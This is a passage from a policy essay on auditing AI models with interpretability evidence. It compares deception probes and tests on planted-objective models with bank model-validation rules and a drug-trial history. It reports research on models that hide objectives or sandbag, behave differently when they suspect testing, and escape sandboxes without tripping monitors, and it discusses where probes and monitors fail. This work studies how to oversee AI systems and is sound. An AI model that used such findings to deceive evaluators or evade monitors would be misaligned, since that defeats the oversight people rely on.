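| Cooney and colleagues' corrected threshold, one dataset | 73.2% | 1% | 6.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 2.8% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 1.9% |

A smaller share of alarms are true at the stricter threshold because false alarms fall by half but detections fall by two-thirds. Both *AgentDecept* rows also overstate this share, because the study counted detections over an agent's whole run but set its false-alarm rate on single turns. If false alarms were independent, an honest run of 20 turns would have about a 33% chance of at least one at the looser threshold.

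A regulator worried about a hidden objective may care more about the cases a test doesn't flag than the ones it does. With 95% detection, the probability that an unflagged case is bad falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. That reduction would be valuable, but it depends on the detection rate. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 that still raised 1% false alarms would catch only 5% of lies. If it didn't flag a case, the probability that the case is bad would fall only to about one in 1,040.

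### Why an auditor needs 59 models

A perfect record on *n* planted models bounds a method's miss rate *m* in the same way that *n* clean tests bound a model's failure rate. To say with 95% confidence that *m* is below 5%, the auditor needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

which means 59 models without a single miss. With one miss, the number rises to 93. Bounding the miss rate below 1% takes 299 models, all of them hits. A similar bound on false alarms needs its own set of harmless models, again 59 if none of them triggers an alarm.

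Existing tests are too small for this. Taylor and colleagues trained ten models over a practice game and the main game, which they say was too few for statistical guarantees. Even ten hits out of ten would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%. Games with human players also take a lot of labor. The blue team had up to 240 person-hours for the five models in the main game, and at that rate 59 models would take over 2,800 person-hours.

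AuditBench has close to the target number of models, with 56, but they are not independent, as the calculation requires. Its main suite contains only 14 behaviours, all planted in the same base model, and a tool that finds one version of a behaviour is more likely to find the others. If the real sample size is 14, a tool that detects every behaviour could still have a miss rate of up to 19%. The hidden properties in the test models must also be a fair sample of those the regulator fears, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample.

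### Whether planted properties are realistic

Planted properties are probably too easy to find, because researchers usually plant them with brief training on one narrow subject, which leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 planted models built from seven base models. Szablewski and colleagues describe this line of work as showing that investigators could often identify what a model had learned by subtracting the original model's activations from the altered model's and amplifying the difference. An objective that emerged gradually over months of training might leave no such concentrated trace, and there may be no earlier version without it to compare against.

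Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method affects whether a hidden quirk can be found. They trained three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into models using seven methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often in the models' outputs. Then they applied activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16.3% when a fresh model learned the quirk by training on the responses of a model that already had it, and to 10.8% when a model acquired the quirk as part of a realistic stage of its original training. The models were small and the quirks trivial, but the results show that the same behaviour can be easy or hard to find depending on how the model learned it.

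Crude training can also make a property harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that many planted models lose general abilities during training. The models in one published set had learned to answer "yes" or "no" according to a hidden rule about buying cars, and some could no longer explain an answer when asked. In 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, Wang and colleagues found that a technique for reading likely next words from the middle layers worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So auditors can't assume that results on planted models are optimistic and mark them down by a fixed amount.

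A more serious doubt is whether the planted model deceives by reflex or by strategy. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) draws this distinction. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Whether or not a probe catches such a reflex, the result might not show how well it would detect strategic deception. Chughtai also worked on the original deception-probe study.

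Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available planted models and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they output. Checking for such a belief is a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify only lies that are detectable in at least some setting. This probably biases the tests towards easier cases.

The main argument for planted models is that they have no good substitute. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that anyone can label with confidence. Some planted models also closely resemble a real threat, since a malicious developer could train a model to fool evaluators just as a red team does. Taylor and colleagues add that their sandbagging models may be harder to catch than models that learned to sandbag by accident, because models trained directly to sandbag don't need to plan the deception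 in written reasoning that a monitor could read.

An auditor could report a method's miss rate for each training recipe separately and rely on the highest one until researchers know which recipe is closest to ordinary training. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

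## Whether internal evidence has improved real decisions

Even a method that finds every planted property is of little use to a regulator if it doesn't improve the decisions of the people who receive its results. Researchers have rarely tested whether internal evidence improves decisions, though two experiments from 2026 come close. In one, researchers used a model's internals to try to correct its mistakes, and in the other, an AI auditor wrote reports with and without internal evidence. There is less public evidence from real use, and most of it comes from the organisations that built the tools.

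### Correcting missed medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two language models could identify which of 400 messages about patients contained a hazard that called for action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of the messages hazardous and 256 benign. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, caught 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down, caught 51 (35%).

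A linear probe on Qwen's activations did much better, with an AUROC of 0.982. The probe was right on 96% of messages and the model on 70%, a gap of 26 points in accuracy. Basu and colleagues instead report a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does, which they get by subtracting the model's detection rate (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%), but these two measures are not comparable. Some of the 26-point gap may come from the scoring, because an answer counted as a detection only if it contained set phrases such as "call your doctor", and the model often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. A better phrase list raised the model's detection rate to 73%.

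The probe may also have had an easier task than the model. A physician wrote half of the messages for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and included 188 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that could tell only which half a message came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The study's probe scored 0.96 even at the earliest layer, so it may have got much of its signal from the wording. The paper doesn't report a comparison with an untrained network, which would have helped to settle this.

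The researchers then tried four ways of using the internal signal to improve answers. The table gives the best result for each, along with a control that used random concepts.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch off 20 hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Switch off random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
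| Fix 20 sparse-autoencoder features at high values (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching at one layer (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Add a steering direction at one layer (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones, so the few corrections probably came from disturbing the model, whichever concepts were changed. Changing the autoencoder features had no effect, which Basu and colleagues attribute to later layers compensating for the change. Changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

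The most successful method took the average difference in activations between caught and missed hazards and added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote its answer. It left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers calculated this difference from the same cases they tested it on. They also reported the method's effects only on hazards, and pushing the model towards raising the alarm could have caused false alarms on benign messages.

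Basu and colleagues advise regulators to require empirical evidence that an interpretability tool helps people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that a transparent design is enough. That advice is sound even if the 53-point figure proves unreliable. Barez (2026) similarly complains in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that the field's methods "rarely connect understanding to action".

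Correcting a model is harder than auditing one, however, because an auditor who finds that a model misses too many hazards can refuse approval without knowing how to repair it. Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that refers suspicious cases to a human, and their negative results do not count against this use. Someone would first have to test the probe on hazards and benign cases from the same source, then check whether clinicians who saw its warnings made better decisions.

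### Audit reports that cite the wrong case

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested what an AI auditor does with internal evidence. The auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, read 60 passages from laws and policy documents and wrote reports on what each one required. It received each passage with ten different versions of an evidence package, producing 600 reports. The internal evidence came from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage, and included labelled autoencoder features and the words that the middle layers seemed to favour.

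As a control, Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from a different passage without telling it about the switch. Reviewers wrote their own summaries of the passages before they saw any reports, then scored 240 reports from the four main versions. In the table, the highest score is 5, and higher scores are worse for misuse.

| Evidence given with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the text | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
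| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes on the text | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor cited evidence belonging to another passage almost as often as the right evidence, with 9.65 citations per report compared with 10.13. It cited 96% of the available autoencoder entries when they belonged to another passage and 93% when they belonged to the right one. For example, its report on a passage about confidentiality and complaints, from China's rules on recommendation algorithms, was partly right but cited internal evidence about transparency from another case.

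In 39 of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, the auditor scored at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse. Only 3 of these 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. All 60 reports received the maximum score for misuse, so the count of 39 only shows how many described the passage correctly, which the auditor could do by reading it. The missing warnings are more worrying, because a regulator who checked only the conclusions of those 39 reports would have found little wrong.

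Adding internal evidence to the notes made reports slightly more useful. But the combined package averaged about 23 entries and the notes alone only about three, so the extra material may explain the gain. Misuse also rose in all 60 cases.

The question in the experiment was what a legal text says, and Gemma's activations have little bearing on that. They would matter more in an audit of Gemma. The auditor was also a small model, and a stronger one or a human expert might have noticed the mismatch. A regulator could still use the same control by giving some reviewers internal evidence from a different model, without telling them, and comparing their conclusions with those of reviewers who received the right evidence. If the conclusions were the same, the internal evidence would not have contributed to them.

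### Why clean test results count for less

The case for internal evidence also depends on how good the alternative, behavioural evidence, is, and it has become weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release for monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The underlying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

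One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

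AISI also asked models to escape from a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

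Another problem is evaluation awareness, where a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility may not believe it, and may not behave differently even if it does. But AISI also found that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether they were being monitored.

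The effect on an audit could be large. As an extreme case, suppose that a model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. Of 1,000 tests without a failure, only 40 would then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions would rise from about 0.3% to about 7%. To calculate that bound, the auditor would have to know which 40 tests to count, and the model's written reasoning may not show this.

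### What developers have reported before release

Interpretability tools might help with that sorting. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The tool consists of two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Anthropic trains them together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. This training rewards descriptions for including information from the activation, but does not directly reward them for being truthful or clear.

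During the audit, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which Opus 4.6 apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they checked these cases with other methods, including changes to the prompts. They also report that AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. That removes one of the doubts about the earlier auditing game with human teams.

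The evidence from Opus 4.6 supported the narrow claim that some of the model's good behaviour occurred in situations it took for tests. This affects how much weight an auditor should give the behavioural results, but does not show how the model behaves in other situations. Anthropic then released the model. The case studies cannot show whether the company would have decided differently, or attached different conditions, without the tool.

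Anthropic now wants more evidence of this type. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites two findings about the limits of behavioural evidence as reasons to develop monitors that read activations. According to Lindsey, the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing, shows that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

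Lindsey's team used to focus mainly on a complete account of how networks work. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months, including investigations of incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A regulator who required a full circuit for every important behaviour would therefore be asking for evidence to which two leading teams now give lower priority.

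### A monitor for AI agents at Barclays

Companies that use models, rather than build them, have begun to try similar methods. In October 2026, Mannix (2026), in *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*, reported on a "research setup" at the British bank that monitors AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling external tools. Two of the bank's analysts discussed their monitoring method in a podcast that month, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos's *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (2026). What appears to be the same method is the subject of a paper from May, Tatsat and Shater's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026). It has four steps:

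1. Just before the agent acts, record its activations at several layers and average them over the last 32 tokens.
2. Convert the averages into features with sparse autoencoders.
3. Apply one probe that estimates whether the task needs a tool, and another that rates the next tool call as low, medium or high risk.
4. Allow the action, block it or send it to a person for review.

Tatsat and Shater tested the probes on recorded agent tasks with two openly available models. For GPT-OSS 20B, the risk probe correctly classified 90.3% of 987 tool calls. But 876 of the calls were low-risk, so labeling every call low-risk would have been correct for 88.8%. The probe rated 49 of the 69 high-risk calls as high, 3 as medium and 17 as low. In live use, those 17 would presumably have gone ahead without review.

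The probe also rated 20 of the other 918 calls as high-risk, so about 71% of the calls it flagged were in fact high-risk. But high-risk calls made up 7% of the sample. If only one call in 1,000 were high-risk, the share of flagged calls that were in fact high-risk would fall to about 3%.

It is also unclear how much the risk probe needs the activations. The risk levels came from keyword rules that count logging in or sending a message outside the system as high-risk. A bank could apply such rules directly to each call before it runs.

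The case for the other probe is stronger, because when an agent wrongly skips a tool call, there is no call to inspect. GPT-OSS skipped 34% of the calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of these. In the main test, however, the probe also flagged 23% of the steps that needed no tool. The researchers trained it on the correct action at each step, so it may detect what the situation requires rather than what the agent intends to do.

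Simpler probes applied directly to the activations were more accurate on these tasks. Tatsat and Shater kept the autoencoder because it shows reviewers which features led to a warning, which they consider valuable in an audit. For the second model, Gemma 3 27B, the main risk features plausibly relate to risk, since they concerned passwords and logins. For GPT-OSS, the top five risk features included "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". These labels would tell a reviewer little about why an action was risky, and Yoo's experiment suggests that an AI reviewer might cite them anyway.

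Tatsat and Shater also removed the most important features to see whether the result changed. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed the tool-need probe's output in 4 of 10 steps. This shows that the monitor relies on those features, but not that the agent does, which they leave for future work to test.

### What published cases leave open

Barclays at least published its probes' errors on labelled data. A developer reporting on a release audit usually has no such labels, because nobody knows for certain whether the real model has a hidden objective or believed it was being tested.

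The developer also chooses which cases to publish. Suppose it used a tool in 40 investigations and described only the five in which the tool found something. A reader could not tell whether the tool had missed something in the other 35 or there was nothing to find. Investigations after an incident avoid part of this problem, since everyone knows the model did something wrong. But the cause is still uncertain, and a convincing explanation of one incident does not give an error rate for the next.

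Researchers would need a trial to find out whether internal evidence improves decisions. They could take models with known properties, including harmless models, and randomly assign auditors to receive behavioural evidence alone, behavioural and internal evidence together, or behavioural evidence with internal evidence from the wrong model. Each auditor would have to approve or refuse the model, and the researchers would compare the share of correct decisions in each group. If internal evidence raised that share from 70% to 85%, the trial would need about 120 independent audits per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

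## How bank regulators validate statistical models

Since the 1990s, bank regulators have had to decide how much evidence about other people's statistical models is enough. In the United States, they mostly publish principles and let experts inside each bank judge the models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for national regulators to adopt, instead sets numerical tests with fixed thresholds for the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. One of these tests comes with a published table of error rates, and regulators have nothing comparable for interchange accuracy.

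### The American guidance

SR 11-7, a supervisory letter from 2011, was the main US guidance on model risk management until *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The three agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

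Suppose such a bank builds a model to predict which mortgage applicants will default. Its validators would first assess the model's conceptual soundness by checking whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. They might ask why the developers left out applicants' other debts. In outcomes analysis, they would compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the predicted default rate was 2% and the actual rate was 4%, the bank would need to explain the difference and perhaps build a new model. Through ongoing monitoring, the validators would continue these checks as customers, products and markets change.

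The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts. These experts need enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough influence to get the model changed. An AI developer's interpretability team may know more about a model than any outsider, but by this definition it provides effective challenge only if it can change or delay a release.

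Interpretability comes up under conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that evaluating a model's theoretical construction is not always practical, and they offer "interpretability measures" and comparison with other models as alternatives. They don't define the term, so it could cover anything from a circuit to a ranking of the inputs that most affect a credit score. This gives mechanistic evidence an official place in model validation, but only as an optional way to assess conceptual soundness. The bank would still compare the model's predictions with outcomes.

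A bank that buys its model from a vendor may not receive the code, the data or the methodology. The agencies say that the same principles still apply and that the bank should understand the model's design and conceptual soundness. They do not explain how the bank could do so if the vendor refuses to share anything.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, so a bank cannot fail it. The FDIC's notice to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), states that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to supervisory criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An interpretability measure can't be decisive by itself under this guidance, which sets no threshold for it to meet.

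### Generative AI in American and Canadian rules

A footnote to SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but other machine learning remains covered. If a bank built a monitor like the one at Barclays, the guidance might therefore cover the probe but not the AI agent it monitors, because the probe applies statistical methods to data to produce an estimate.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists the exclusion among the main changes from the 2011 guidance, along with a narrower definition of "model". Some commentators saw the exclusion as a retreat. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues instead that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply.

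On the day of publication, the OCC (2026) said that the three agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December, but examiners were already asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to a Reuters report relayed in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for "Super Intelligence", a recent executive order's term for AI. Under it, a bank may classify an AI system by the possible consequences of failure, its authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments could therefore count as riskier than an advanced model that helps staff write drafts. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*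 (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. This framework is not enforceable either, and the summary mentions no particular measurement for such events.

Canada's approach is broader. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers. It covers any model that processes data to generate results, including AI. During the consultation, firms asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI replied that firms could base a model's risk rating on how they use it, but that the guideline's principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. OSFI also made no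 allowance for vendors unwilling to share documentation.

Under the Canadian guideline, reviewers who are independent of the developers assess conceptual soundness and performance, and the explanation they need depends on what the model is for. The firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if other controls compensate for them or if it can justify using the model anyway. It could therefore record a poor interchange score as a weakness and still approve the model. This flexibility makes sense while interpretability methods are unreliable, but it also means a good score alone could not determine whether the model is approved.

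### A backtest with published error rates

The Basel Committee's backtest leaves less to judgment. Each day, a bank's model estimates a loss that the bank's trading should exceed on only 1% of days. If the estimate is €10 million and the bank loses €12 million, the day counts as an exception. The Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts models by the number of exceptions in 250 trading days (about a year). A model with up to four is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the amber zone (yellow in older texts), and one with ten or more is in the red zone.

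A correct model should have 2.5 exceptions on average, but it can have an unlucky year. If the days are independent and each has a probability *p* of being an exception, then

P(*k* exceptions) = C(250, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01, and the probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four exceptions are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. They add up to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone 10.8% of the time. If the model's loss estimate covers only 97% of days, *p* is 0.03, and the same calculation shows that the faulty model stays in the green zone 12.8% of the time.

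The table shows the chance of landing in each zone, calculated from the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Share of days the loss estimate covers | Average exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% (correct model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
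| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low. If the Committee rejected models only at seven exceptions or more, it would reject 1.4% of correct models but accept 37.5% of models with 97% coverage. It therefore uses the amber zone for results that could come from either a good or a bad model. The bank must explain every exception, and supervisors should encourage it to provide more information before they act.

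Many of these warnings would be false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 banks have a model with 97% coverage and the other 900 have a correct one. About 87 of the faulty models would fall outside the green zone, but so would about 97 of the correct ones. A regulator who banned every model outside the green zone would ban more correct models than faulty ones.

The Committee can accept this because the penalty rises gradually. Supervisors multiply the model's risk figure by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 after five exceptions and by 2.00 in the red zone, where they may also ban the model. The first increase is about 13% because five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and if losses follow a normal distribution, raising the loss estimate by that much brings coverage back to 99%. A bank with a correct model and an unlucky year has to hold more capital for a while, but it can keep trading.

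The published probabilities also make weak thresholds easy to spot. In a year, an individual trading desk must have no more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level and no more than 30 at the 97.5% level. According to the Committee's table, a model with 97% coverage would stay within the first limit 96% of the time, so an auditor who saw only that a desk had passed that limit would learn very little.

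More data would help. The Committee starts the amber zone at the smallest number of exceptions for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. With 1,000 days of data, the amber zone would start at 15 exceptions. A correct model would then leave the green zone about 8% of the time, and a model with 97% coverage would stay in the green zone well under 1% of the time. But collecting 1,000 days of data takes four years, and the bank may well have changed the model by then.

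The error rates also depend on the days being independent, which is doubtful in a crisis, when large losses tend to cluster. In very rare cases, such as severe stress across several markets, the Committee lets supervisors excuse accurate models that produce many exceptions. The backtest counts exceptions without measuring their size, so a loss of €11 million and a loss of €100 million count the same against an estimate of €10 million.

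### Checking a risk model against a pricing model

The Basel test closest to interchange accuracy is the profit-and-loss attribution test. A trading desk values its positions with detailed pricing models, while the bank's risk model may simplify those valuations or leave out some factors that affect prices. The test checks whether the risk model still tracks the pricing models closely enough.

The bank takes a trading desk's positions from the end of the previous day and calculates their profit or loss using the current day's market data, once with its pricing models and once with its risk model. Suppose the desk holds options, and the pricing models show a loss of €2 million while the risk model shows €1.6 million. Trading during the day cannot explain the difference because both calculations use the same positions. The risk model must have used different data, valued the options differently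 or left something out.

The bank then compares the two series over the latest 250 trading days in two ways. The first is Spearman's rank correlation. The bank ranks the days from 1 to 250 by each series and calculates

*ρ* = cov(*R*₁, *R*₂) / (*σ*₁ × *σ*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two sets of ranks, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are their standard deviations, and cov is their covariance. The second is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares the distributions. For any amount of profit or loss, the bank works out the share of days at or below that amount in each series, and the distance is the largest difference between the two shares. Each day counts for 0.004, so a distance of 0.09 corresponds to between 22 and 23 days.

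| Zone | Rank correlation | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | Result for the desk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 | Keeps its model |
| Amber | Any result that is neither green nor red | Any result that is neither green nor red | Keeps its model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70 | Above 0.12 | Must use the regulator's standardised approach |

A desk needs both green results to be in the green zone, while a single red result puts it in the red zone.

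The test needs two measures because each catches errors that the other misses. If the risk model produced the right 250 values on the wrong days, the distributions would be identical but the rank correlation could be close to zero. If it halved every profit and loss, the rank correlation would be 1, but the distance between the distributions would be about 0.16 for normally distributed results, which is in the red zone.

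Smaller errors can go undetected. If the risk model understated every profit and loss by 20%, the correlation would still be 1 and the distance would be only about 0.05, so the desk would pass. For normally distributed results, a loss estimate that is 20% too low covers about 97% of days instead of 99%. If every desk had the same fault, the bank would fall outside the green zone of the bank-wide backtest in about seven years out of eight. The Committee describes the two tests as complementary, and this example shows why a regulator would want both.

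The Committee's guidance has no error table for the attribution test, so its error rates are less clear than the backtest's. The Committee gives a p-value of 0.264 for the distance of 0.09, which means that two independent samples of 250 days from the same distribution would differ by at least that much about 26% of the time. But the two series in the test cover the same days, so a good risk model should reach that distance less often, and 26% is not the test's false-alarm rate. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2059* (European Commission, 2022) nevertheless writes both measures into EU law.

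### What interchange accuracy would need

Interchange accuracy also compares a simple model with the complicated one it is supposed to describe. The two tests differ in most other respects:

| | Attribution test | Interchange accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What has to match | Daily profits and losses from the risk model and the pricing models | Outputs of the algorithm and the network after the same swap |
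| Who picks the data | Nobody, since the bank must use the latest 250 trading days | Whoever designs the test |
| How the two models are lined up | The bank documents limited changes to the input data | A search fits the alignment map to increase the score |
| What failure costs | A surcharge, or loss of the internal model | Nothing, until a regulator sets a rule |

In one respect, interchange accuracy is a more thorough test than the attribution test, which covers only market moves that actually happened. If the risk model leaves out a factor that did not move during the year, the attribution test will not reveal the omission. A researcher who swaps internal states can create combinations that no ordinary input would produce. However, someone has to choose the swaps, and a provider could choose easy ones. A bank, by contrast, cannot remove a bad day from its backtesting record, and any day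 for which it can't calculate a result counts as an exception. Even so, banks have found ways to skew their internal models.

The Committee's rules for aligning input data could be adapted for alignment maps. The risk model and the pricing models can use different data providers or record prices at different times of day. A bank may change the risk model's inputs to match those of the pricing models, but it must document and justify the change and compare the risk model's results with and without it. It may not change the pricing models' inputs to match the risk model's, or adjust either series to remove small remaining discrepancies.

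A regulator could similarly require a provider that measures interchange accuracy with a flexible alignment map to also report the score for a plain rotation. If the flexible map scored 96% and the rotation 54%, the regulator would see how much the result depended on the choice of map, though not which score was right. The provider could no longer present the 96% as though that choice did not matter.

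The two tests also need different levels of accuracy because failing them has different consequences. A desk that fails the attribution test moves to the standardised approach, so a false alarm costs the bank money but does not stop the desk from trading. Basel Committee rules require banks to run the attribution test every quarter, and a desk that returns to the green zone and meets the backtesting limits can use its model again. An AI regulator that can only approve or refuse a model has no such fallback. It could create intermediate outcomes, such as limits on what the model may do or a requirement for human review. A mechanistic test with error rates of around 10% might be accurate enough to trigger those, even if it were too unreliable to justify a refusal.

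### Banks see their losses

The most important difference between validating a bank's model and auditing an AI for rare, catastrophic behaviour is how often failures can be observed. Banks learn every trading day whether their loss estimates held, and losses exceed even a correct model's estimates often enough for supervisors to count the exceptions. Suppose an AI regulator tolerates one serious failure in a million uses and wants to detect a rate of three in a million. It would need results from 2.5 million uses to get roughly the same error rates as the Basel backtest, because the expected numbers of failures would again be 2.5 and 7.5.

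A popular chatbot could reach 2.5 million uses quickly, but someone would have to recognise the failures. A trading loss appears in the bank's accounts whether or not the bank's model predicted it, but if an AI model quietly sabotages code or misleads a user, there may be no record that anything went wrong. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, the regulator can't wait for five of them before moving the model into an amber zone. Banks hold capital to survive the exceptions, and there may be no equivalent protection against the worst failures of an AI model.

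Without a backtest, interchange accuracy would have to catch more errors than the attribution test does. The risk model that understated everything by 20% shows the kind of error that might go undetected. A hypothesised algorithm could match the network on nearly every swap and still miss the small difference that matters, and there would be no record of outcomes to reveal the mistake.

Bank regulators check a model against frequent, observable losses, then rely on it for the larger, rarer losses that worry them most, which they do not test directly. The capital rules consider losses over longer holding periods, but the Basel Committee's backtests use one-day losses because a bank's portfolio changes too much over several days to compare predicted and actual losses fairly.

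An auditor could do the same with a probe. The tool-need probe that Tatsat and Shater tested predicts whether an agent's task calls for a tool. People can label thousands of such cases, so a year of predictions would give reliable error rates for tool use. To rely on a similar probe for sabotage, the auditor would also need evidence that error rates carry over from common to rare behaviour. The deception probe's record is discouraging, since it worked on prompted lies but did little better than guessing on trained-in ones.

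## When medicine and toxicology accept evidence of mechanism

Drug regulators often have to decide whether something they can measure today predicts an outcome that may be years away. They sometimes accept evidence of mechanism (how a drug or chemical acts inside the body) as a partial substitute for counting outcomes. A trial of heart drugs in the late 1980s showed that relying on such evidence can go badly wrong.

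### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, the heart can produce extra, badly timed beats, and patients with many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to save lives. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began two years later to test whether suppressing the extra beats after a heart attack prevented sudden death.

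The trial's design favoured the drugs. *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991) explains that the researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drug had already had its intended effect in every patient they compared.

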